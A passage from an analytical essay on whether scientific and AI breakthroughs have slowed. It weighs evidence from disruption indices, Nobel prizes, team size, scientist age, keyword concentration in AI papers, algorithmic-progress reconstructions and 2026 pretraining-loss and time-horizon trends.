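The survey also doesn't measure how many good discoveries did not win, since the number of prizes hardly changes. But the best discoveries from a larger pool of candidates should usually be better. Clancy notes that the number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so even the flat results for chemistry and medicine fit the idea that discoveries of a given importance have become harder to make.

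The prizes have also shifted towards older work. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the prize-winning papers were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, but by 2015 only about half were. Collison and Nielsen took the lack of prizes for recent work as a bad sign, but it may instead mean that the committees have a backlog and want to honour older scientists before they die. Clancy doubts this, because committees can still move quickly when they want to. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR that was less than a decade old. One quick prize doesn't rule out a backlog, though. Physics prizes since the survey have also gone to work from the 1990s, including the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star.

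### Shares, numbers and rates

The share of disruptive papers has probably fallen, though by much less than the 2023 averages suggested. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which the share scoring above zero dropped from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Growth in R can't explain this drop, because R affects only the size of a score, not whether it is positive. Missing references in older records and longer reference lists in newer papers could still explain some of it.

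The evidence on the number of breakthroughs is more encouraging. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that the number of papers with disruption scores above about 0.3 stayed stable from 1965 to 2020. Missing references inflate the early counts and longer reference lists reduce the later ones, so the true number may well have risen. After correcting the patent records, Macher and colleagues found that the number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016.

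However, a paper can score as highly disruptive with only a few citations, so a stable number of disruptive papers could hide a fall in the number of important ones. The Nobel survey is a better measure of importance but covers very few discoveries. It shows no sign of a fall after 1950 in chemistry or medicine, but some sign of one in physics.

Major discoveries may well arrive about as often as they did fifty years ago, but the number per researcher has most likely fallen. According to Clancy, the number of papers per author stayed at around two a year for most of the last century and has risen in recent decades. If the number of highly disruptive papers is stable while the numbers of papers and authors grow together, each author produces fewer of them. Even if the number of highly disruptive papers had doubled, it would not have kept up with a workforce that grew tenfold. This agrees with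 the economists' estimates of falling research productivity.

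## Do breakthroughs need more people, and do more people bring more breakthroughs?

If each researcher now produces fewer breakthroughs, hiring more researchers may or may not make up for it, depending on why breakthroughs need people. More people make more attempts, which helps even if they never talk to each other. They can also divide up a body of knowledge that has become too large for one person, but this helps only if they work together. They may also give each other more ideas to combine, although a newcomer who thinks like everyone else adds few new ones.

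The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether people try different approaches. If a hundred people each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. If all hundred try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still 1%.

### The burden of knowledge

The best-known account of the division of knowledge is Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). (He is not the Charles Jones who worked on the growth equation.) Benjamin Jones argues that because nobody is born knowing anything, as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study longer, learn a smaller part of the field, or both.

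In his model, the knowledge behind a field forms a circle, and each innovator learns one arc of it. People with wider arcs have ideas more often, but turning an idea into an invention takes the whole circle, so people with short arcs need teammates. If technology advances fourfold and the knowledge in a field also grows fourfold, innovators respond by learning twice as much as their predecessors. Each then covers half as large a share of the field, so a team needs twice as many members.

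This has the same effect as a lower φ in the growth equation. If existing ideas would otherwise help research enough to make φ equal 1, and an innovator's output is proportional to the share of the field they cover, φ falls to 0.5 in the example. Steady growth then takes more and more researchers, even though ideas haven't run out. We therefore can't use growth statistics to distinguish the burden of knowledge from the exhaustion of easy findings.

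Jones found three other signs of the burden in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Lone inventors also became more specialised, since the chance that their next patent was in a different field fell by about 6% per decade.

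The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields, from furniture to nuclear technology, but average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones suggests that people crowd into fields that are easy to learn until the rewards there fall. As a result, he argues, innovators in every field train for about as long, and those in deeper fields cope by specialising more. To measure depth, he counted the patents that each patent cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors whose patents had higher counts worked in larger teams and switched fields less.

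Exhaustion alone gives inventors no obvious reason to specialise, so this is decent evidence that the burden exists. But teams may also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because complex equipment needs more operators. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter wasn't a random sample. The delay is also small. At 0.66 years per decade, people start 2.6 years later after four decades, a loss of less than a tenth of a typical career. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy implies that research productivity falls about eightfold in that time. If the burden explains much of that fall, it must be mainly by narrowing what each person knows.

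The burden may also be getting lighter. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, suggest that search engines, language models and ready-made tools let researchers use work from distant fields without years of training. After journals put their text online, researchers became slightly more likely (by 0.043 standard deviations) to cite those journals' papers as they would a tool, without citing related work. Since journals chose when to go online, something else may have caused the increase.

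### Do larger populations invent more?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a population needs enough people just to keep the skills it already has. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky ones are better. If a typical copy falls short by α, and β measures how much the copies vary, then the best skill in a population of N people changes each generation by an average of

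β(ln N + 0.58) − α

The best of N copies improves with ln N, like the best of N draws from an exponential distribution. Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. A population needs about 4,500 people to keep a hard-to-copy skill for which α is nine times β, but only about 600 if α is seven times β. A population of 2,000 would gradually lose the first skill while improving the second.

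Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia, its people stopped fishing and making bone tools and cold-weather clothing. Critics such as Dwight Read replied that Tasmanians may have given up fishing because they could get more food for the same effort in other ways. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents and other relatives and rarely from the best expert in the whole population. If so, total population matters less than how many skilled people each learner can watch.

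In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tools, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Population seems to matter here, though Hawaii had only five or six times as many kinds of tools with 250 times as many people. Ten societies are also too few to rule out the effects of other differences between the islands.

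Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) held the environment constant by having people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After a demonstration, players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and they could learn from others in their group. Larger groups preserved more of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep making both tools. But Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no benefit from letting people watch more makers of paper aeroplanes before building their own. The advantage of larger groups may depend on how hard the task is to copy, as Henrich's model implies.

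The economist Michael Kremer applied the argument to the whole world in 1993. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something others can use, a population twice as large advances twice as fast. For most of history, better technology mainly let more people survive, without making them much richer. The population's growth rate should therefore have risen in proportion to its size, and estimates from one million BC until the 1960s roughly fit this. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. In 1500, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about a third of a person, and mainland Australia about 0.03.

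This evidence is suggestive, but the early population figures are partly guesswork, and the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate. Kremer's simplest version sets both λ and φ to 1, which doesn't fit the modern record of rising research effort and steady growth. The results for small societies are also a poor guide to modern research. In Henrich's formula, every doubling of the population adds the same amount, so going from 4,000 people to 8,000 helps as much as going from 4 million to 8 million. Most scientific fields probably also have enough people that their knowledge is no longer at risk of being lost.

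### Small teams and large fields

Larger groups can also make breakthroughs less likely. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Papers with one author were as likely as papers with five to be among the most cited 5%, but the single-author papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. The pattern largely held when the same person worked in teams of different sizes, so it is not fully explained by more original people preferring small teams.

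The result relies on the disruption index, which can count a useful tool as disruptive even if it didn't overturn anything, because authors can cite the tool without citing its sources. Fang and Evans tried to identify such cases by looking at what else authors cite alongside a paper. If authors cite it mostly with later work that builds on it, the paper serves as a foundation. If they cite it mostly with its own sources, it extends earlier work. If they cite it with neither, they are probably using it as a self-contained tool. About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive were of this last kind.

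The foundation measure identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index did. When Fang and Evans used it to compare teams, those with about four members were the most likely to produce foundational work, while teams of one or two did best at producing work that others reuse as a tool. Small teams were still more likely than large ones to produce foundational work, but people working alone were not. This fits Jones's model, in which a few specialists together can carry out an idea that none of them knows enough to carry out alone.

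Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, that share was nearly 17%. The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans argue that researchers who face too many new papers rely on papers that are already famous, so no new paper gets enough attention to become famous too.

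*Innovation by Displacement* gives the example of Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein, which is still among the most cited in molecular biology. But researchers can use the same method to study different questions, so a stable list of famous papers doesn't prove that a field is stuck. Fields also get older as they grow, which makes it hard to know how much of that stability comes from size.

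### Newcomers, stars and ageing fields

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens when a field loses a dominant figure. They compared the subfields of about 450 leading life scientists who had died while still active to similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

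The timing of an early death has little to do with how promising a subfield is, so this is strong evidence that leading scientists can deter others from entering. The outsiders were already doing research elsewhere, so their work didn't require more scientists overall.

The evidence on ordinary scientists is weaker. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found that topics changed more slowly in fields with a larger share of older scientists. The ageing tended to come before the slowdown, but they didn't claim to have identified the cause. Cui and colleagues then published a study of 12.5 million scientists in *Science* in May 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the average age of the work scientists cite rises by about one month for each year of their careers. Pittwire (2026) adds that the paper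 a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication. As scientists age, they make more unusual combinations of existing ideas but score lower on disruption.

A month per year adds up to only two and a half years over a thirty-year career. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the disruption scores also rank countries implausibly. In the study's own data, 57.5% of Iraqi papers and 56% of Nigerian papers score above zero, compared with 26.9% of Chinese papers, although scientists in all three countries have similar career ages.

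Cui and colleagues had also used the end of mandatory retirement for American academics in 1994 as a natural experiment. American scientists' references became older relative to British scientists', but Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant in just two of the years studied. References had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994, with no visible break that year. The result therefore gives little reason to bring back mandatory retirement.

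Fang and Evans found that scientists with longer careers produce slightly more foundational work and much less work that others reuse as a tool. Older scientists may score lower on disruption mostly because they produce less of this reusable work. The same caveat applies to Baten's (2025) finding, from a sample of 28 million articles, that teams with a larger share of beginners scored as more disruptive.

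Other measures do support the idea that younger scientists are more open to new ideas. Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) describes a study that dated terms in biomedical papers by when they first appeared. Scientists were most likely to use new terms in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* reports a similar early peak in citations among biomedical scientists. Simple averages can hide this peak, because the least innovative people tend to stop publishing and drop out of the data.

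If newcomers are more receptive, growth may help a field partly by raising the share of newcomers. If everyone works for 35 years and the field grows by 5% a year, nearly half of its researchers are in their first ten years. If the field stops growing, that share eventually falls to 29%.

### Has AI research used up its own ideas?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that a field can suffer from too many people doing the same thing. They contrast AI with Tasmania, where the trouble supposedly came from too few people. They studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, focusing on three AI breakthroughs: AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012; the Transformer, a network design from 2017; and the large language models that have spread since 2022.

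They first measured how concentrated attention was. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all occurrences. The keyword coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. The coefficient for citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

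AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues labelled authors each year by whether they published mostly in AI, systems or theory. Of 918,862 changes of label, 54% were switches into AI. Because this is more than half, switches into AI must have outnumbered switches out, so AI gained researchers from the other two areas. But some of these switches are probably noise, since someone who writes one paper a year on the border between AI and systems can seem to switch repeatedly.

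Lu and colleagues find that researchers are most likely to move into AI at an age of 31.8, counted in years from their first publication. They therefore describe the typical switcher as mid-career, but someone who first published at 25 would be about 57 at that point.

Reviewing seems to have suffered as well. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, across 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and workshops. Lu and colleagues suggest that many newcomers have started reviewing and that reviewers increasingly receive papers outside their expertise.

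The claim about exhaustion depends on a count of nouns, each standing for an idea. A noun qualifies in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is new in the first year it qualifies and dead once it has failed to qualify for three years in a row. The active ideas are the nouns that have qualified at least once and are not dead.

By this measure, the share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then fell each time. Each breakthrough also raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, and the number grew towards it. The number later dropped slightly below the ceiling in the AlexNet period and much further below it in the Transformer period. Since 2022, it has started to bend downwards before reaching the new ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough draws people in more completely than the last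 and uses up the variety that the next one would need.

Nouns are a rough substitute for ideas. "Attention" was a common word long before it named a mechanism in neural networks, so that idea wouldn't count as new, while the name of a minor dataset might. Lu and colleagues got similar results with noun phrases, which can include "language model" as well as its separate words. But researchers can also rename an old idea, and since 2022 many have used language models to help write their papers, which may have changed their vocabulary more than their research. The count also treats all losses alike, so the number of active ideas falls when one good method replaces ten bad ones, even though the field is better off.

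The ceilings are doubtful too. Lu and colleagues fitted a separate curve with six adjustable numbers to each period, and 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly values. A curve that flexible can pass close to almost any six points, so a good fit doesn't show that a ceiling existed. Even if the declines are real, two or three breakthroughs are too few to show that each decline is steeper than the last.

The downturn since 2022 is the least certain part. The data come from December 2025, so they include no 2026 papers to confirm which nouns qualified in 2025. Papers from late 2025 were probably also missing, which would make it harder for nouns to qualify in 2024. These gaps alone could bend the curve downwards unless the last two years are left out. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period is too short for a definite claim.

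Lu and colleagues found similar cycles in structural biology, first with a powerful form of electron microscopy and then with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the influence of large companies on computer science. But AlphaFold brought a fairly small rise in new ideas and a much larger rise in active ones. They think it revived research on proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve. If so, a breakthrough can bring neglected ideas back into use as well as crowd ideas out.

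Lu and colleagues also warn that conferences may be making the narrowing worse by asking people who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation, 5 of 100 scientists submit about a third of all papers. When reviewing depends strongly on submissions, those five also do roughly a third of the reviewing, rather than a twentieth, and the accepted papers increasingly match their tastes. But the simulated reviewers penalise a mismatch with their taste 7.5 times as heavily as low quality, so some narrowing is built in. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, not a forecast.

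Attention in computer science has probably narrowed since 2017, judging by keywords, citations and AI's growing share of papers. There is much weaker evidence that this narrowing has used up the ideas needed for the next breakthrough. AI systems kept improving rapidly while the count of nouns was curving downward, so the count is at best a poor measure of current progress.

### Researchers and directions

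The share of researchers working outside the most popular approach can fall without their number falling. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, with 20 on each of 50 approaches. The field grows to 10,000, with 9,000 on one approach and 1,000 spread evenly over the other 49. A standard measure of variety, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, drops from 50 to 1.2. Yet each of the less popular approaches still has about 20 researchers and may be just as likely to succeed as before.

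If the field had stayed at 1,000 while 900 people moved to the popular approach, each of the other approaches would have only about two researchers. Jones's model suggests that this could be too few to cover the necessary knowledge. A rise in concentration that is harmless in a growing field can therefore be very damaging in one of constant size. In computer science, AI's rise from 40% to 55% of papers leaves the number of other papers unchanged if the total grows by a third. Even then, the other approaches could suffer if funding, computing power or reviewers' attention shifts to the popular one.

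The effect of extra people also depends on the kind of breakthrough. They help improve an existing approach even if they all work in the same direction, because they make more attempts and divide up the knowledge. Replacing the approach depends more on how many alternatives have enough people to develop them.

A new direction doesn't have to come from combining distant fields, though. *Innovation by Displacement* points out that Turing's 1936 paper on computation cited only seven works, all standard reading for a logician of the time. He replaced his colleagues' axiom-based account of logic with one based on machines. The study also found that, among 41 million papers, those with more unusual combinations of sources tended to be less disruptive.

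The number of papers can also rise while the range of topics shrinks. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. The range of topics shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption. Scientists who were already productive may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may account for only part of the difference in output.

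## Has AI itself advanced in bursts?

AI research has had booms and "winters", terms that mostly describe its funding. Funding, public attention and the systems' abilities have often moved separately, so the field can look stuck by one measure while it advances quickly by another.

### Money, attention and capability

The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and government money followed in the United States and Britain. American agencies cut their support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government ended most of its support for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill attacked the field's record in 1973. Funding returned in the 1980s, when companies invested in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. That boom ended after 1987, when the market for the specialised computers that ran many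 of these systems collapsed.

Chess programs improved through both winters. The best program of 1967 had a rating of about 1,400, the level of an ordinary club player. By 1983 the best had reached about 2,200, which is master level, and by 1988 about 2,500, roughly grandmaster strength. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year, with no visible slowdown from the budget cuts. Researchers also worked out many parts of later systems when few people were paying attention to the field. Backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers, became widely known in 1986. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it, dates from 1997.

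Image recognition after 2012 looks much more like a burst. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. The winner's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, then to 16% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and to 12% and 7% in the next two years. AlexNet's basic design went back to the 1980s, but researchers now had over a million labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to learn from them. So old findings did come together suddenly, but data and hardware were at least as responsible as any new insight.

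Public attention to AI does not always rise and fall with technical progress. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that ChatGPT, which made AI famous in late 2022, ran on technology that was already almost a year old. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several publications asked whether progress was slowing or had hit a wall, even though GPT-5 scored 69 out of 100 on one composite of leading benchmarks and GPT-4 scored 25. Obsolete explains that people compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older systems. If models improve by 20 points a year, a release every two years brings a jump of 40 points and a release every three months brings 5, so frequent releases can make the same progress look like a slowdown.

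### Choosing the eras

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the fossil theory to this history directly and divide AI into five eras:

| Era | Years | Event that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding ideas | 1943–1956 | Dartmouth workshop |
| Rule-based AI | 1956–1986 | Collapse of expert systems |
| Statistical methods | 1986–2012 | AlexNet |
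| Deep learning | 2012–2017 | Transformer |
| Generative AI | 2017– | – |

They then split the last era into four epochs, with breaks at GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

These events are of very different kinds: a workshop, a market crash, a contest result, a network design and a product launch. A history of AI capability would probably leave out ChatGPT. The rise of expert systems in the early 1980s falls in the middle of an era here, though a business history could hardly omit it. The abstract also ends the epochs at a slightly different point from the main text, naming the "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025, when a Chinese laboratory's model wiped $589 billion off market values.

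Baciak and colleagues do propose a formal test. If pᵢ is the share of all AI use that goes to system i, they calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which is high when use is spread over many systems and low when one dominates. A transition occurs when H rises faster than some critical rate. But they never set that rate or calculate H from real data, so the dates rest on their judgement. The test would also miss an obvious kind of revolution. Suppose ten systems have equal shares, which makes H 2.3, and then one of them takes 91% and leaves 1% to each of the others. H drops to 0.5. A new system has taken over the field and the test registers nothing, because it responds only to rises.

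They also cite a statistical finding as independent support. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, rose by about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. This is a real change, but it is from one steady rate to a faster one, so the earlier period wasn't stasis.

Others divide the history differently. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with a new age of research now beginning. His dates have no break at the Transformer, whereas Lu and colleagues, who counted the nouns in computer science papers, found breaks at 2012, 2017 and 2022. Everyone agrees on 2012, which has the clearest measured jump. The choice of later dates depends on what one wants to explain.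 The eras also get shorter toward the present, but that may only be because recent events seem more important.

### Two ideas and eleven doublings

Progress can also be measured by how much computation each idea saved, rather than by when breakthroughs occurred. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that this gain was about 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023.

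They started with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to see how much worse the model gets. On small models, most changes made little difference. Newer activation functions, better ways of encoding word order and newer training schedules each gave a gain of less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding generous figures from other studies for untested ideas, such as better training data, raised the total to only about 76x, which left most of the 22,000x unexplained.

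They found a likely explanation by training both kinds of network at a range of sizes. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest shrinks as computation C grows:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

They measured an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for an early style of Transformer. This small difference means that the Transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale. The table uses their fitted curves, with rounded figures.

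| Operations used to train the Transformer | Operations an LSTM needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6 × 10^19 | 60 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided computation between larger networks and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into larger networks. With a hundred times the computation, a developer following their advice would make the network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind team that built a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, so roughly tenfold each. Following the 2020 advice makes training slightly less efficient for small models, and the loss is greater for large ones.

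The table above assumes the corrected balance. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two effects at the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because the gains multiply, they are easiest to compare by the number of doublings each contributes.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
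| Total | About 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

On a logarithmic scale, two ideas therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. They would still account for 72% of the full 22,000-fold gain, which is 14.4 doublings.

### How one idea can look like steady progress

Suppose that after someone invents the Transformer, nobody has another idea and companies only train larger Transformers each year. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM would still rise every year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. The computation used to train notable models has grown by about 4.1 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at this pace the measured gain grows by about 63% a year. Over six years it would rise about nineteenfold. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same sequence of models, which also includes one later refinement worth a factor of 2, shows no growth.

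So a smooth curve of "algorithmic progress" may really be a curve of spending. In the earlier example of a hundred industries, the curve was smooth because many independent jumps averaged out. Here there is one jump, and its benefits arrive slowly because they depend on spending, which grows slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth exponentials suggest. Their evidence supports the claim that a few advances account for most of the gain, but two events are too few to tell whether advances cluster in time.

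The extrapolation is also very long. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the largest runs used about 10^17 operations. Reaching the scale of 2023 means extending the curves by a factor of about 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860, and one less favourable way of redrawing the curves gives 17 to 2.16 million. The two large changes supply most of the gain in every case. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the online comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, gave a total of 6,930 and a share of 89%, so the share has changed less than the total between versions.

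A harder problem is that almost nobody has tried to make LSTMs work well at large scale, whereas developers spent years finding good settings for Transformers. With similar tuning, LSTMs might scale better, which would make the most important number in the reconstruction smaller.

### Was the record ever smooth?

The 22,000-fold estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used about 231 language models tested on the same standard texts, and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their main model assumes that algorithmic progress was exponential at a constant rate, although people often cite the result as a steady trend. The model estimates only that rate, so it would have produced a smooth curve even if progress had come in two large jumps.

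They did try versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change, closer to what Gundlach and colleagues later proposed. These fitted almost as well as the main model. The historical record was apparently too noisy to distinguish a stream of small improvements from a few large ones. The doubling time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, doubling every 5 months would give a gain of about 17 million times, while doubling every 14 months would give about 380 times.

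*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows that the apparent agreement between theirs and other estimates is partly accidental. Three well-known figures imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one, which has fallen largely because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

Better data may be the biggest omission from the reconstruction. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in model design between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in training text. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2025, developers could draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to pick out the most useful pages. Taken at face value, the results imply that most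 progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case, though it also suggests that new designs are starting to matter more again.

If better data caused most of the gain, progress was probably less concentrated than accounts centered on the Transformer suggest, since cleaning and filtering text is a long series of small jobs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They note that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, which would mean that data played a modest role. But they measured how well models predict ordinary web text, and better data may help much more with tasks such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats both a large and a modest role for data as plausible, and warns that relaxing the usual assumptions could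 change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The causes of the gain are still much less certain than the gain itself.

### What happened in 2026

The closest thing to a textbook plateau and burst in recent AI is in a series of measurements that OpenAI kept private until November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' log-perplexity, a form of loss, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

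For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years instead of less than one. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed very little.

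Yet OpenAI's models improved enormously during those three years. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is only one stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and they let it reason at length before it answers. Neither shows up in pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point when he published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

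| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and the second-lowest capability score. One ingredient of AI progress had plateaued, but developers made progress with a different one.

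The steep fall in 2026 also needn't mean that discoveries came quickly. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. A forum commenter, gw (2026), gives a more specific version in *gw's Shortform*, writing that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and that one of its founders described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the ideas may have arrived fairly evenly and the company released their benefits together. This explains the bend well, but it relies on outside guesses about what happened inside the company.

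The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the sample of code was small, and a two-line fit to about a dozen models will find a bend somewhere even if the change was gradual. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.5, but only 16% if it is zero.

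Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November had much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than the company's best public model. It also reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than many outsiders had assumed. Better methods or data must therefore have contributed a lot.

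### Faster trends

Measures of what finished models can do mostly show a trend that has become steeper. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update that put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for more recent models, and METR's own November 2026 report gives 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours.

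Single points on this curve are unreliable. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5 had scored 3 hours six months earlier, so the doubling time between them could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. But later measurements have continued the faster trend for long enough that noise in one model's result can't explain it.

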